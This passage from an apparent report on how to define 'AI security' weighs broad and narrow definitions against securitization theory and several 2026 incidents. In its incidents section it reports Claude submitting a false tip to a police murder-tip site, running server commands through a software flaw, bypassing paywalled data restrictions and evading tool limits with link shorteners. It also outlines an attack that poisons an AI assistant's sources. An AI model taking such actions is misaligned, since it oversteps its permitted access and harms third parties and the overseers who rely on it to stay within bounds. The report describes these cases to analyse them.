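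But the agency used its model for about five years before the scandal became public. During that time it kept paying hundreds of thousands of households, and the courts kept upholding its decisions. Anyone judging the system by whether it kept working would have thought it was doing well. The political crisis came when people found out, so an official who cared only about stability would have had a reason to keep the files secret.

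A supporter of the broad view can reply that hidden injustice makes an institution fragile. The Dutch National Ombudsman had already called the agency's approach disproportionately harsh in 2017, and if the agency had listened, it might have spared both the parents and the cabinet. This reply works well when there are many victims and they eventually get a hearing. It is weaker for the 120 honest newcomers at the hypothetical benefits office. The office owes them fair treatment even though they may be too few, and have too little access to journalists, to threaten anyone's hold on power.

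Some wrongs cause little harm. In 2018 the Dutch tax authority still held data on the second nationalities of 1.4 million citizens, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. It did not need the data, because Dutch nationality alone was enough for a claim. Most of those citizens probably never noticed, and no institution was in danger, but the authority was still breaking the law by keeping the data.

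The two views conflict directly when the system itself is unjust. For example, a government might use AI to identify critics from their writing and arrest them. If the critics learn to disguise their style and the software stops working, engineers might retrain it within a week, allowing the arrests to resume. By the wording of the broad definition, the system is resilient because it absorbed a disturbance, recovered and adapted, but an ethicist would say its recovery made things worse.

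Supporters of the broad definition can avoid this result by adding the test of human security. Adding it seems right, but the test then supplies a moral standard that robustness and resilience can't.

Justice does not guarantee stability either. A benefits office could explain every decision and treat newcomers and settled residents alike, yet still make them all wait 18 weeks because it has too few caseworkers.

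### Attempts to join ethics and safety

Several researchers think that the separation between AI ethics and AI safety has done damage. In *AI safety on whose terms?*, Lazar and Nelson (2023) observed that big AI companies were reportedly investing in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that handled harms from existing systems. They argued that the technical agenda for safety was inadequate, and that only a *sociotechnical* approach, which studies a model together with the people and institutions around it, could limit the dangers of advanced AI. Their short paper argues about priorities and doesn't test whether the approach works. The Dutch case supports their argument, because an engineer who examined only the model would have found the nationality indicator but missed the unsent reminders.

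*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) would join the fields by counting any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI as safety research. Work on bias and privacy would then have to compete on its merits with work on catastrophes. The definition would cover the Dutch parents' losses, but it fits less well with wrongs that do little harm, such as the needless records on 1.4 million people. It has the same difficulty with due process, because even a real fraudster has a right to hear the accusation and answer it.

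*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) examines what safety researchers already do. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh started with 2,666 papers from two databases and 117 more found by following citations from influential work. They kept 383 and sorted them into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, while the few papers that directly discuss existential risk from AI fell into the smallest group, on undesirable behaviour. The paper concludes that AI safety continues the ordinary safety engineering of fields such as aviation and medicine, and that it should welcome people who do not share the worry about human extinction.

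Their review is good evidence that safety research covers more than extinction, but weaker evidence that safety and ethics have already merged. They searched for words beginning with "safe", "robust" and "align", so they were bound to find a lot of work on robustness. Discrimination is not one of the eight types, though violations of privacy and of ethical principles appear under other headings. They also stopped collecting in November 2023 and left out online forums, where much of the discussion of extinction takes place.

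Silva finds a much wider gap, using language models to classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten major conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 0.5% to 6.4% of the total, and in 2025 they outnumbered ethics papers for the first time, by 1,282 to 1,213. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics papers, and eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race.

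Part of the gap comes from the definitions. Silva counted work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems as safety, put most work on robustness in another class, and usually assigned social bias to ethics. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh included robustness, which helps explain why they found a broader field. Silva anticipated this problem and also checked the words researchers used, whatever class their paper was in. Of 254 papers that focused on race, only three described racial harm in the language of safety. This is better evidence of a real division, although an abstract can leave out something the paper discusses.

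Few of the safety papers were about catastrophes either. Only 28 of them, or 1.3%, were mainly about controlling AI systems, deception by AI, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risks. Most of the rest covered the inner workings of models, attacks on them, or ways of training them. So it would be too simple to say that concern about extinction has displaced research on discrimination.

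The division matters more when it determines what organisations must act on. The Ada Lovelace Institute and Full Fact objected to the neglect of bias when AISI changed its name in February 2025. AI companies make a similar choice in their safety frameworks, which list the dangers that require them to add safeguards or stop. According to Silva, most of these frameworks cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but set no threshold for discrimination. Two exceptions are Cohere's, which covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use, and Nvidia's, which requires an independent ethics committee to review "unlawful discrimination at scale". How much Nvidia's rule protects people depends on what the company means by "at scale", since 120 newcomers at a single benefits office might not count.

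## The case against calling social problems security problems

Some scholars of international relations think it is a mistake for campaigners to call unfair AI a security problem to get governments to act, even though governments find money for security quickly. They argue that when a government treats something as a security problem, it tends to cut debate short and claim powers that people would normally refuse it.

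### How an issue becomes a security issue

In securitization theory, declaring a security problem is an act, like making a promise or a bet (Wæver, *Securitization and Desecuritization*, 1995). Someone who says "I promise" is making a promise rather than describing one. Similarly, a minister who declares a security problem is claiming a special right to use whatever means are needed to stop it.

For Wæver, a security problem must threaten the political order itself and so "alter the premises for all other questions". If the state collapses, its policy on schools no longer matters, so a threat to the state's survival seems to deserve attention before everything else.

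In their 1998 book, Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde distinguished three conditions an issue can be in. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) summarises them. A non-political issue gets little attention from politicians or the public. A political issue goes through ordinary debates, laws and budgets. A securitized issue escapes those ordinary rules, and it gets there in four steps:

1. Someone with authority declares that a referent object, such as the state or the economy, faces an existential threat.
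2. The speaker says that normal procedures can't deal with the threat and asks for exceptional measures.
3. An audience, such as the public or a parliament, accepts both claims.
4. The government takes measures that ordinary politics would not have allowed.

In ordinary politics, members of parliament might argue over how many caseworkers the hypothetical benefits office should hire. A minister would make a *securitizing move* by telling them that gangs with AI will destroy the welfare state within a year unless the office can read every applicant's private messages and stop payments without appeal. The move succeeds if parliament agrees. An article on E-International Relations, a website about world politics, adds that audiences can also challenge the proposed response. Parliament might believe the minister about the gangs and still refuse to let anyone read the messages.

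The size of a danger does not determine whether governments treat it as a security problem. Critical Legal Thinking points out that traffic accidents kill many more people each year than terrorist attacks, but governments have used terrorism to justify mass surveillance and the suspension of civil rights. The threat can still be real, as the gang at the benefits office is, and the minister could even be right about it. Wæver later called "securityness" a quality "not of threats but of their handling", as quoted in E-International Relations' *Conceptualizing Security*.

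### Why Wæver wanted less security

Wæver's slogan was "less security, more politics!", which goes against the common assumption that more security is better. He meant that people are best off when they face no existential threat and can argue about their problems in the ordinary way. He called returning an issue to ordinary politics *desecuritization*.

Wæver developed the idea from the Cold War. Communist governments in Eastern Europe could describe almost any demand for change as a threat to the state's survival, and then use force against the people making it. West German politicians such as Willy Brandt responded by first accepting the existing order, which took away some of the governments' excuses. Wæver thought this helped to soften the regimes, though he did not claim it brought them down in 1989.

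Wæver's discussion of the environment is closer to the debate about AI. By the end of the 1980s, activists and some officials were calling environmental damage a security threat. Wæver doubted that this made sense, partly because security policy deals with opponents who want something, while most environmental damage is unintentional. He also cited the researcher Richard Moss, who warned that using the word "security" encourages a centralised state response, which is rarely the best way to deal with pollution. People who think in terms of threats also tend to blame foreigners and overlook their own contribution. Buzan preferred to treat the environment as an economic issue and make producers and consumers pay for the damage they cause.

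Much of this applies to the benefits office. Nobody intended to retrain the model on bad data, and an intelligence officer looking for an enemy would find the gang but might well miss the corrupted database. Wæver also warns that security is a conservative idea, which defends whatever exists, and this fits an office that has been treating newcomers unfairly for years.

But Wæver accepted at the end of the essay that securitization may sometimes be necessary, for example to stop Europe from breaking up into rival powers after the Cold War. His preference for normal politics is a strong default that allows exceptions for good enough reasons.

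### Who decides how safe is safe enough

Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that AI companies and AI safety organisations have used talk of an arms race with China to replace established safety engineering with weaker methods of their own.

They contrast this with the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on commercial nuclear power. Starr wanted societies to decide how much risk they would put up with, which is their *risk tolerance*. From that comes a *risk threshold*, the level above which someone has to act. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year, about the same as the risks of routine living that people normally accept. In a population of a million, that means

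10⁻⁴ × 1,000,000 = 100 deaths a year at most.

Once a society has set a threshold, engineers can work backwards to what each part of a system must do. Suppose a plant would overheat dangerously once in ten years without protection, and the public will accept this once in 50,000 years. The automatic shutdown then has to make the accident 5,000 times rarer, so

highest acceptable failure rate = 1 ÷ 5,000 = 0.02%.

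The shutdown can fail at most twice in every 10,000 times the plant needs it, which is within the range engineers call Safety Integrity Level 3 (0.01% to 0.1%). The operator then writes a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that this particular plant meets the requirement.

Starr also saw that people can add up harm in different ways. On what he called an individual scale, one person disabled for a year is worse than 365 people disabled for a day each. By that reasoning, one tenant waiting 18 weeks for housing benefit is worse than 126 tenants waiting a day each, although the total number of days is the same. A societal scale focuses on events that kill many people at once. Starr thought that democracies use a mixture of the two, while autocracies and armies rely too much on the societal scale. He thought that engineers in a democracy should measure risks and leave others to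 decide which ones to accept.

Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI companies have taken over that decision and muddled the method. Google DeepMind's safety framework, for example, describes setting a target on the basis of a safety case, but a safety case is supposed to show that a system meets an existing target. They also criticise claims that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" without specifying what counts as one or how small the chance must be.

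They also object to general tests of what a model can do. An aviation authority approves a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and nobody approves vehicles in general. Similarly, a high score on puzzles does not show that a model is fit to help choose military targets. Their example is an Israeli algorithm that used mobile phone data to estimate how many civilians were near a target, but did not account for phones that were switched off or children who didn't have one.

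Khlaaf and Myers West propose that legislatures, courts and civil society jointly decide how much AI risk people will accept, including how many deaths, and in which uses. Until then, they say, armed forces should keep their existing standards and test each AI system for the job it will do.

Their point about the order of the steps is convincing, because a company that sets its own target can choose one it already meets. But the nuclear precedent is less democratic than they suggest. The limit they quote was Starr's own recommendation, and he had worked to commercialise nuclear power. They also admit that agreeing on tolerances can take years or decades, which is a long time when new models appear every few months.

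They are least persuasive when they dismiss dangerous capabilities as speculative. That position was easier to defend in April 2025 than it is now that AI models can mount sophisticated cyberattacks. A government can't learn what a criminal could do with a model from a threshold set for one approved use, so it also needs general tests of capability.

### When regulation looks unpatriotic

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, law professor Abiri (2025) examines how the same arms-race reasoning affects legislation. He uses "Regulation Sacrifice" to mean the belief that a country should drop its safety rules until it has won the AI race. Once politicians equate leadership in AI with national security, he writes, "regulatory leniency becomes the only patriotic option", and anyone who proposes a rule seems to be helping China.

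OpenAI told the US government that state laws on AI could undermine national security. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but it was never enacted. These laws can cover automated decisions, so the ban, which politicians justified by rivalry with China, could have removed protection from people whose benefit claims a computer had rejected.

Abiri argues that the sacrifice makes sense only if three assumptions are all true.

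The first assumption is that a lead in AI lasts. On Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025.

Abiri's opponents must also assume that rules slow companies down a lot. He answers that good rules can speed them up. Britain's financial regulator let companies test new products under supervision, which cut the average time to authorisation by 40%. In the United States, the median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process in 1992 and again later. He accepts that bad rules are costly, and cites an estimate that the Dodd-Frank Act added more than $50 billion a year to American banks' costs.

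Finally, the argument for racing requires that winning the AI race make a country safer overall. Abiri thinks that racing without rules makes disinformation, biological weapons and loss of control over AI more dangerous. In May 2023, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly sent share prices down. The usual proposals for dealing with such fakes are labels that record where a picture came from, disclosure of how platforms recommend content, and legal liability. Abiri argues that all of these depend on regulation.

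Abiri's evidence that leads are short is good, but even a short lead can give a country time to prepare its defences. He himself says the sacrifice might be rational if a year's lead brought decisive benefits.

Abiri's evidence on delay is mixed. China's mandatory security assessment held up Baidu's chatbot ERNIE Bot for about six months. He mentions this to show that China regulates AI too, but six months is a long time in a race where leads last only months. He adds that most leading Chinese models later completed the assessment within weeks, once the paperwork was standardised.

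If Abiri is right about the three assumptions, dropping its rules wouldn't benefit a country even if it acted alone. The United States could then keep its rules for its own benefit, without waiting for China to agree. Abiri's title suggests a different situation, a trap in which each country gains by dropping its rules, whatever the other does, and both end up worse off. A country in that trap would need a treaty before it could safely regulate.

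Events since 2025 only partly support him. The White House Accord's request for outside audits of AI companies relied on security arguments, so security language can lead to more oversight, even if that oversight is only voluntary.

### Which definition the critics reach

Abiri's argument is about countries that fear falling behind a rival, so it applies to the national-security sense of "AI security" but not to the benefits office, which has no rival. He also doesn't object to calling social problems security problems, since he treats disinformation as a threat to national security and uses this as a reason to regulate.

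Khlaaf and Myers West also write partly to defend American national security, warning that weak standards will give adversaries more to exploit. But their question about who sets the limits applies to the broad definition too. A ministry that promises a resilient benefits system has to decide how long a wait is tolerable for applicants. If it leaves that decision to the company that sold it the model, the applicants have no say, and the broad definition does not prevent this.

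Wæver's criticism applies most directly to the broad definition, because he was writing about attempts to extend security from armies to welfare and the environment. By his own theory, though, the definition does not securitize anything. A minister who hires caseworkers out of the normal budget has declared no existential threat and suspended no rules, even if the press release mentions "security". Using the word could still make it easier for a later minister to ask for more than the normal budget and rules allow.

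### Taking the word back

Supporters of human security can reply that they chose the word "security" to take it away from the state. UNDP's list of threats includes repression by the state, so anyone who accepts the list has a reason to oppose the minister who wants to read applicants' messages.

Wæver doubted that the concept of security could be extended beyond the state. He wrote in 1995 that it had no literature or tradition "in non-state terms", a claim that is hard to maintain after three decades of writing on human security. His other doubt is easier to defend. People who say that security is "not only" about armies "but also" about welfare may keep the old meaning and just give the state more things to defend.

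Another reply is that security language brings money and attention. Even Buzan, who preferred to treat the environment as an economic issue, thought the idea of national security had "enormous power" to mobilise people. Critical Legal Thinking reports that some critics of Wæver's school want governments to securitize climate change for this reason.

Losing the label can also hurt people. *Reconstructing desecuritisation* (2011), a research review, describes Megan MacKenzie's study of former fighters in Sierra Leone, where women missed out on funding and attention that men received. The review uses "silencing" for cases where an issue leaves the security agenda and drops out of politics altogether. So a campaigner who avoids the word "security" needs another way to keep the issue in public debate. But extra money is useful only if it reaches the right people, and a security budget might pay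 for analysts to track the gang without adding caseworkers at the office.

The best reply is that resilience work needs no emergency powers. The experts whom Demos brought together recommended supporting local news and media literacy, among other things, and a parliament can fund both through an ordinary vote. This work resembles what Wæver wanted, which was to turn threats into challenges that a society can handle by ordinary means, an aim he borrowed from the researcher Egbert Jahn. For example, an office with plenty of caseworkers can handle a surge of false applications as routine work.

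Even so, people can lose their freedoms without an emergency. *Reconstructing desecuritisation* explains that security measures can become so routine that nobody has to justify them any more. If the office starts sharing every applicant's records with the police because of one gang, it may still be doing so years after the gang has gone. Avoiding the word "security" doesn't always protect people either. The Dutch benefits office ruined families under ordinary anti-fraud policies.

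### A wide concept in the hands of the state

Critics can answer that governments have used a broad definition of security to control more of people's lives. According to Wæver, during the Cold War the word came to mean mainly military defence in the West, while Eastern governments widened it to include the economy and foreign interference in their domestic affairs. Those governments saw almost any contact between their societies and the West as potentially dangerous. East Germany's secret police, officially the Ministry for State Security, kept files on millions of people.

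This is good evidence that a wide concept of security can serve a surveillance state, but weaker evidence that it creates one. Wæver's explanation is that these governments lacked legitimacy and feared their own populations. They would probably have spied on people under any definition of security. The wide concept gave them a justification that could cover every part of life.

China's rules for generative AI are a current example, though they are more about controlling speech than surveillance. According to Abiri, the 2023 rules require security assessments and adherence to "core socialist values". A Chinese official could defend these requirements as keeping the political system robust against AI, which is close to the wording of the broad definition.

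Democracies can also stretch the concept of security. In 1991 Jacques Delors, then president of the European Commission, called security "an all embracing concept" and used that idea to argue for joint European action on crime, drugs and terrorism. Wæver also cites Elizabeth Ferris, who found that talk of threats was displacing the older view of immigration as a humanitarian or economic matter. Both cases show a wider idea of security changing how democracies discussed a social issue, though neither proves that surveillance followed.

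Supporters of the broad definition could guard against this by including protection from the state itself, as UNDP did. They could also drop the word "security" and speak only of "societal resilience", though the work may then attract less money.

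## Whether the broad definition excludes anything

Without the word "security", the broad definition would still cover AI systems and every political, social or economic system they interact with, which now includes most institutions in rich countries. A minister with £10 million for AI security might be asked to fund more caseworkers for the benefits office, better protection for a laboratory's model weights, and a grant for local newspapers. All three fit the broad definition, so it would not help her choose between them.

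The political scientist Roland Paris raised this problem with human security seven years after UNDP popularised the idea. In *Human Security: Paradigm Shift or Hot Air?*, Paris (2001) called the term "so vague that it verges on meaninglessness". He complained that it covered everything from physical security to psychological well-being, so it gave little guidance to policymakers who had to rank competing goals. He still proposed keeping "human security" as the label for a broad category of research.

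Another political scientist, Keith Krause, thought human security was significant because policymakers had adopted it. Policymakers have adopted "societal resilience" too. But their adoption of a term does not answer Paris's objection, since ministers may like a term precisely because it never forces them to choose.

### Seven questions

The political scientist David Baldwin thought that people should keep the ordinary concept of security and be more specific each time they use it. In *The concept of security* (1997), he defines security as "a low probability of damage to acquired values", where acquired values are things people already have and care about. He chose the word "damage" so that the definition would cover more than damage done by enemies. For example, a building code makes an earthquake less likely to bring down a house, though it doesn't prevent the earthquake. By the same reasoning,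 the definition covers a Christmas rush that causes a bank's fraud model to make mistakes.

Baldwin then asks seven questions. For the hypothetical benefits office, the answers might be:

- *Security for whom?* Honest people who apply for housing benefit.
- *For which values?* Their income and their homes.
- *From what threats?* Floods of AI-written applications, and mistakes by the model.
- *How much?* Nobody waits more than two weeks, except perhaps in one year out of twenty.
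- *By what means?* Reserve caseworkers and identity checks.
- *At what cost?* The caseworkers' wages, which the ministry could have spent on something else.
- *In what time period?* The next five years, since rejecting every doubtful application might look like a success for one winter.

Nobody has to answer all seven questions every time. Baldwin thinks that "for whom" and "for which values" are enough to define security, and that people usually also need "how much" and "from what threats" to understand each other. The other three, means, costs and time, matter when comparing policies.

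System security already specifies what to protect and from whom. The broad definition includes a very long list of whom to protect but doesn't specify the threats. Read literally, it covers a burst pipe that floods a benefits office that uses AI.

The broad definition excludes a few things. Baldwin warns that security against threats to all of a state's values is "virtually useless for distinguishing among policy objectives". He writes "virtually" partly because even a concept that broad separates protecting what people have from getting them something new. Using AI to discover a medicine would therefore not count as security. The broad definition also mostly excludes a consistently unfair model, unless the unfairness destabilizes an institution, as it did in the Netherlands. These exclusions would not help the minister with her three requests.

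Asking "how much security?" would help her most. Some scholars hold that security comes before everything else because people can't enjoy anything without it. Baldwin replies that this is equally true of air, water and food, and that a glass of water is worth more to someone in a desert than to someone drowning in a lake. The value of more security likewise depends on how much good it would do.

With 100 checks a week, someone who joined the benefits office's queue four weeks into the flood had to wait 18 weeks. The same formula gives 7 weeks for 200 checks, 3.3 for 300, 1.5 for 400 and 0.4 for 500. So the first 100 extra checks save that person 11 weeks, the next 100 save 3.7, and the two after that save 1.8 and 1.1, although each 100 checks cost about the same. At some point the money would do more good in the overloaded court. The minister can work this out under either a broad or a narrow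 definition, but only if someone has first told her whose waiting time counts.

### Three incidents from 2026

The definitions lead to different answers about some real incidents. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 think up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a Philadelphia police site that takes tips about unsolved killings. Claude filled in and submitted the site's form, indicating that it might have information about one of the murders.

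The police knew nothing about this until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes their statement that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families" and investigators looking for answers.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also describes other cases, in which Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own tools. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact. That fits what the police found, but Anthropic was assessing its own model, and the impact in Philadelphia was small because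 the tip ended up in spam.

The second incident cost far more. In October, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The Jerusalem Post's *Binance: Hackers used fake job interview to compromise computers in attack* (2026) gives the company's account:

1. In June, an engineer who worked on Binance's wallets, which store cryptocurrency, downloaded a tool that the hackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the login details, but the hackers had found out who was on the wallet team.
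2. In September, a second engineer was looking for a new job. He or she interviewed with a company that did not exist, met its supposed chief executive online, and downloaded malicious code.
3. On 20 October, the hackers used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's own internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' computers.
4. On 29 October, they used one of those computers, with login details stolen from the other developer, to start the theft. They emptied 233 million units of one currency out of five wallets in four minutes, and were still taking coins nearly four hours after they began.

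The exchange closed for several days and used its reserves to replace the coins. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* that security experts said about $3 billion of the stolen money had been frozen. The FBI blames a North Korean hacking group, and North Korea denies it.

In the same month, on 21 October, PHP's developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws in the programming language, which an estimated 70% of websites use. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026).

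Word of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to break into websites before their owners could fix them. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation (which runs Wikipedia) and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported no mass attack. The precautions may have prevented one, or there may never have been much danger.

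### The same incidents under each definition

The table adds four more cases: a thief copies a company's model weights, the Dutch benefits office wrongly accuses parents of fraud, a companion chatbot harms a young user, and technology companies borrow heavily to build AI. The verdicts are this report's own, and some were hard to decide.

| Incident | System security | National-security sense | AI safety (narrow) | AI ethics | Broad AI security |
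|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False tip in Philadelphia | No | Borderline | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Binance theft | Only the AI tool | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| PHP emergency | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Stolen model weights | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Dutch benefits scandal | No | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Companion chatbot | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Borrowing to build AI | No | No | No | No | Yes |

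The broad definition covers all seven cases. This is a less serious flaw than it seems, because every case was listed for having something to do with AI. But an official can't use the definition to decide which cases to take on, since it includes them all.

The PHP emergency falls outside system security because PHP is not an AI system, so an engineer who protects models would pass it to colleagues in ordinary cybersecurity. It does fall under the national-security sense. A security agency would want to deal with it, since AI may help hostile states exploit such flaws. At Binance, only the hijacked AI tool falls under system security, because the wallets that held the money were ordinary software.

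The Philadelphia tip belongs to safety because nobody attacked Claude. Stealing weights involves an adversary, so it belongs to security, even though the model may still work perfectly afterward. The tip is borderline for national security. Anthropic briefed the White House on the cases that involved government agencies, but one false message in a spam folder doesn't threaten a state. The tip also raises an ethical question of accountability, because the police weren't told about it for 81 days.

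The victims in the Dutch and chatbot cases are parents and a young user, so someone who protects people has a strong reason to step in, while someone who protects states has little. In the borrowing case, no model misbehaves or is attacked, and nobody is treated unfairly, so only a definition that includes economic systems covers it.

These disagreements come from different answers to Baldwin's questions about whom to protect and from what, not from disputes about the facts. Baldwin treats economic, environmental and military security as forms of one concept, and broad AI security, system security and the national-security sense seem to be forms of one concept too. An engineer and a minister who disagree about PHP could settle it by specifying what they want to protect, without first agreeing on the true meaning of "AI security".

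### Three possible limits

A supporter of the broad definition could try to make it more selective by adding a condition. The three conditions tested here, and the verdicts on them, are this report's own analysis and do not come from Paris or Baldwin:

- *Impairment*: an institution or service that people rely on must do its job noticeably worse.
- *Causation*: AI must be a material cause, so that without it the harm would not have happened or would have been much smaller.
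- *Spread*: the harm must spread beyond where it started, or last.

The verdicts depend on what has happened so far, not on what might happen later.

| Incident | Impairment | Causation | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| False tip in Philadelphia | Removed | Kept | Removed |
| Binance theft | Kept | Probably removed | Kept |
| PHP emergency | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Stolen model weights | Removed | Removed | Kept |
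| Dutch benefits scandal | Kept | Uncertain | Kept |
| Companion chatbot | Removed | Kept, if the chatbot made the difference | Kept, if the harm lasts |
| Borrowing to build AI | Removed | Removed | Removed |

#### Impairment

This limit excludes the false tip because the police could still investigate murders. If Claude itself counted as the impaired service, the tip would be included, but so would almost every mistake any model makes. The limit also excludes the stolen weights, since the company's model still works after a thief has copied it. That is hard to accept, given that RAND has set out five levels of protection against such theft.

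The definition still covers the PHP case, but only because the service got worse when the BBC and others limited access to their own sites. Strangely, this means the precaution counts as the damage. Under the same definition, a site that had the same flaw but stayed open and happened to escape attack would have had no security problem.

Baldwin's definition avoids this because it is about the *probability* of damage. The limit could likewise cover functions that are impaired or likely to be. But then the stolen weights would count again, and the borrowing might too if lenders seemed likely to lose their money. Since many threats are plausible, what the definition excludes would depend mostly on how "likely" is interpreted.

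#### Causation

The Binance hack is the hardest case. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal says only the hijacked tool was new. The other steps used a poisoned download, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused login details and overly broad permissions, and he says "none of it required a model". If he is right, the hackers could probably have robbed Binance without AI.

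Segal runs a company that detects suspicious activity in video calls, so he has a commercial reason to draw attention to fake interviews. According to the public record he worked from, the hackers used the AI tool to reach two developers' computers, but the record gives little detail about what the tool did. If the hackers had no other way in, AI was a material cause after all. *Crypto industry hit by three or four hacks a day* (Ingham, 2026) reports that Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, blamed AI more generally, telling the Oxford Union that the industry suffers three or four hacks a day as AI helps attackers. Even if that is true of the industry, it is not evidence about this theft. Investigators of the money laundering thought it ran on ordinary automation supervised by people, not on an AI agent.

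The Dutch case is uncertain for a different reason. The model selected parents for checks, but the rules and the officials caused most of the harm. One could say that AI caused some parents to become victims without causing the scandal itself.

The limit excludes the theft of model weights because AI is the target of the theft, not its cause. That seems wrong, and requiring AI to be a material cause *or a material target* would fix it. The revised limit still excludes the burst pipe at the benefits office and the borrowing, which comes from investors' hopes about AI and not from anything done by or to an AI system.

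#### Spread

*SoK*, a review of AI in critical infrastructure (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), defines *cross-system cascade risk* as the possibility that a local failure involving AI spreads to other systems through the connections between them. In its example, an electricity company uses an AI assistant that searches manuals and incident reports. An attacker corrupts one of those sources, and the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action. A tired operator accepts the recommendation, which puts more stress on neighbouring systems. Other automated tools then reuse the corrupted information and slow the repair.

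The six banks that bought the same fraud model face this kind of risk too. A map of power lines or payment links would not show it, because the risk comes from their shared supplier.

Whether harm has lasted depends on who was harmed. Binance reopened within days and is repaying its customers, so for most of them the harm may soon be over. But Greig quotes a former deputy director of the FBI as saying that about half of the money had moved so many times that recovering more would be extremely difficult, and that North Korea spends stolen money on weapons of mass destruction. For a government, the same theft could matter for years. The limit therefore can't replace the question "for whom", because applying it requires answering that question first.

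The limit excludes the Philadelphia tip because it neither spread nor lasted. Harm from a companion chatbot, however, may be permanent even if it stays within one family.

### Which limit is worth having

Together, the three limits make a poor definition of security. An official who applied them all would keep only the PHP emergency and perhaps the Dutch scandal. They would exclude a theft of $6.3 billion even though they include the PHP emergency, in which nobody had reported a mass attack.

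Baldwin's article suggests why, by criticising definitions that build importance into the meaning of "security". The scholar Richard Ullman, for example, counted something as a threat to national security only if it made life worse "drastically" and quickly. Baldwin objects that this rules out minor security threats "by conceptual fiat", and that nobody can then ask whether security deserves more money than other goals, because the answer is yes by definition. Impairment and spread have the same fault, because they are mostly ways of saying that an incident was serious.

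Both still help rank incidents that the definition already covers. The Philadelphia tip can count as an AI security problem and rank near the bottom. If agents sent the police 10,000 convincing tips a day, the problem would rank at the top under the same definition.

Thapa and colleagues limit their subject by place instead, studying only critical infrastructure such as energy, water, health care and finance. This at least specifies "for whom". But their definition has some of the fault that Baldwin describes, because it covers systems whose disruption would "significantly" affect safety, the economy or essential services. It might also exclude a small benefits office, even though someone could lose their home if that office failed.

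Causation, with the addition about targets, is the best of the three limits because it sorts incidents by subject rather than by seriousness. With it, the broad definition would become something like "keeping AI systems, and the institutions around them, working when AI is a material part of what threatens them or of what is under attack". That still covers a great deal, but it excludes the burst pipe, the borrowing and probably the Binance theft. The excluded cases matter too, but financial regulators can handle the borrowing, and the police and ordinary cybersecurity teams can handle the theft.

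The definition limits which problems count as AI security, but it doesn't limit the remedies. Reserve caseworkers would help the benefits office cope with a surge of AI-written applications or with a natural disaster such as a flood, so a ministry could pay for them from its AI security budget or its disaster budget.

The limit's main weakness is that causes take time to establish. Binance first blamed one engineer's laptop and later found "additional points of breach", and the hackers had destroyed some of their traces before leaving. On the night of 29 October, nobody could have known whether AI was a material cause. An official can use the limit to divide next year's budget or compile last year's statistics, but an emergency team that waited to establish the cause would respond too late.

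## Whether a society's robustness can be measured

An official who has decided which problems count as AI security still needs to find out whether her spending makes anything more robust. She first has to be specific, as with Baldwin's questions about security, and name a function, a disturbance, and a level of performance that people will accept.

Whether the hypothetical benefits office does worse or better during the flood depends on which function is measured. It settles 1,550 of the 2,000 applications it receives in a week, or 78%, where it used to settle all of them. It pays 90% of honest applicants at once, down from 96%. But the number of honest people it pays each week rises from 1,000 to about 1,380, because many more apply.

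The ecology paper *From Metaphor to Measurement* (Carpenter, Walker and colleagues, 2001) argues that anyone who measures resilience has to specify "of what to what", and over what period and area. A farming region may survive a drought only because the state sends help, and if many regions need help at once, the state itself may be at risk. Similarly, every benefits office in a country could look resilient on paper because each plans to call in the same retired caseworkers, who could not staff all the offices at once.

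Measuring too small an area can also mislead. Bengio and colleagues give the example of New York after Hurricane Sandy in 2012. The airports resumed operations fairly quickly, but road and rail delays stopped airline staff from getting to work, so flights were still late.

### The size of the dip

For a single service, earthquake engineers have a well-known formula. Michel Bruneau and colleagues proposed it in 2003 in *A Framework to Quantitatively Assess and Enhance the Seismic Resilience of Communities*. Let Q(*t*) be how well the service works at time *t*, as a percentage of full performance. If the disturbance comes at time *t*₀ and the service is back to normal at *t*₁, then

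loss of resilience = ∫ [100 − Q(*t*)] d*t*, from *t*₀ to *t*₁.

On a graph, this is the area between a flat line at 100% and the curve of actual performance. A larger area is worse.

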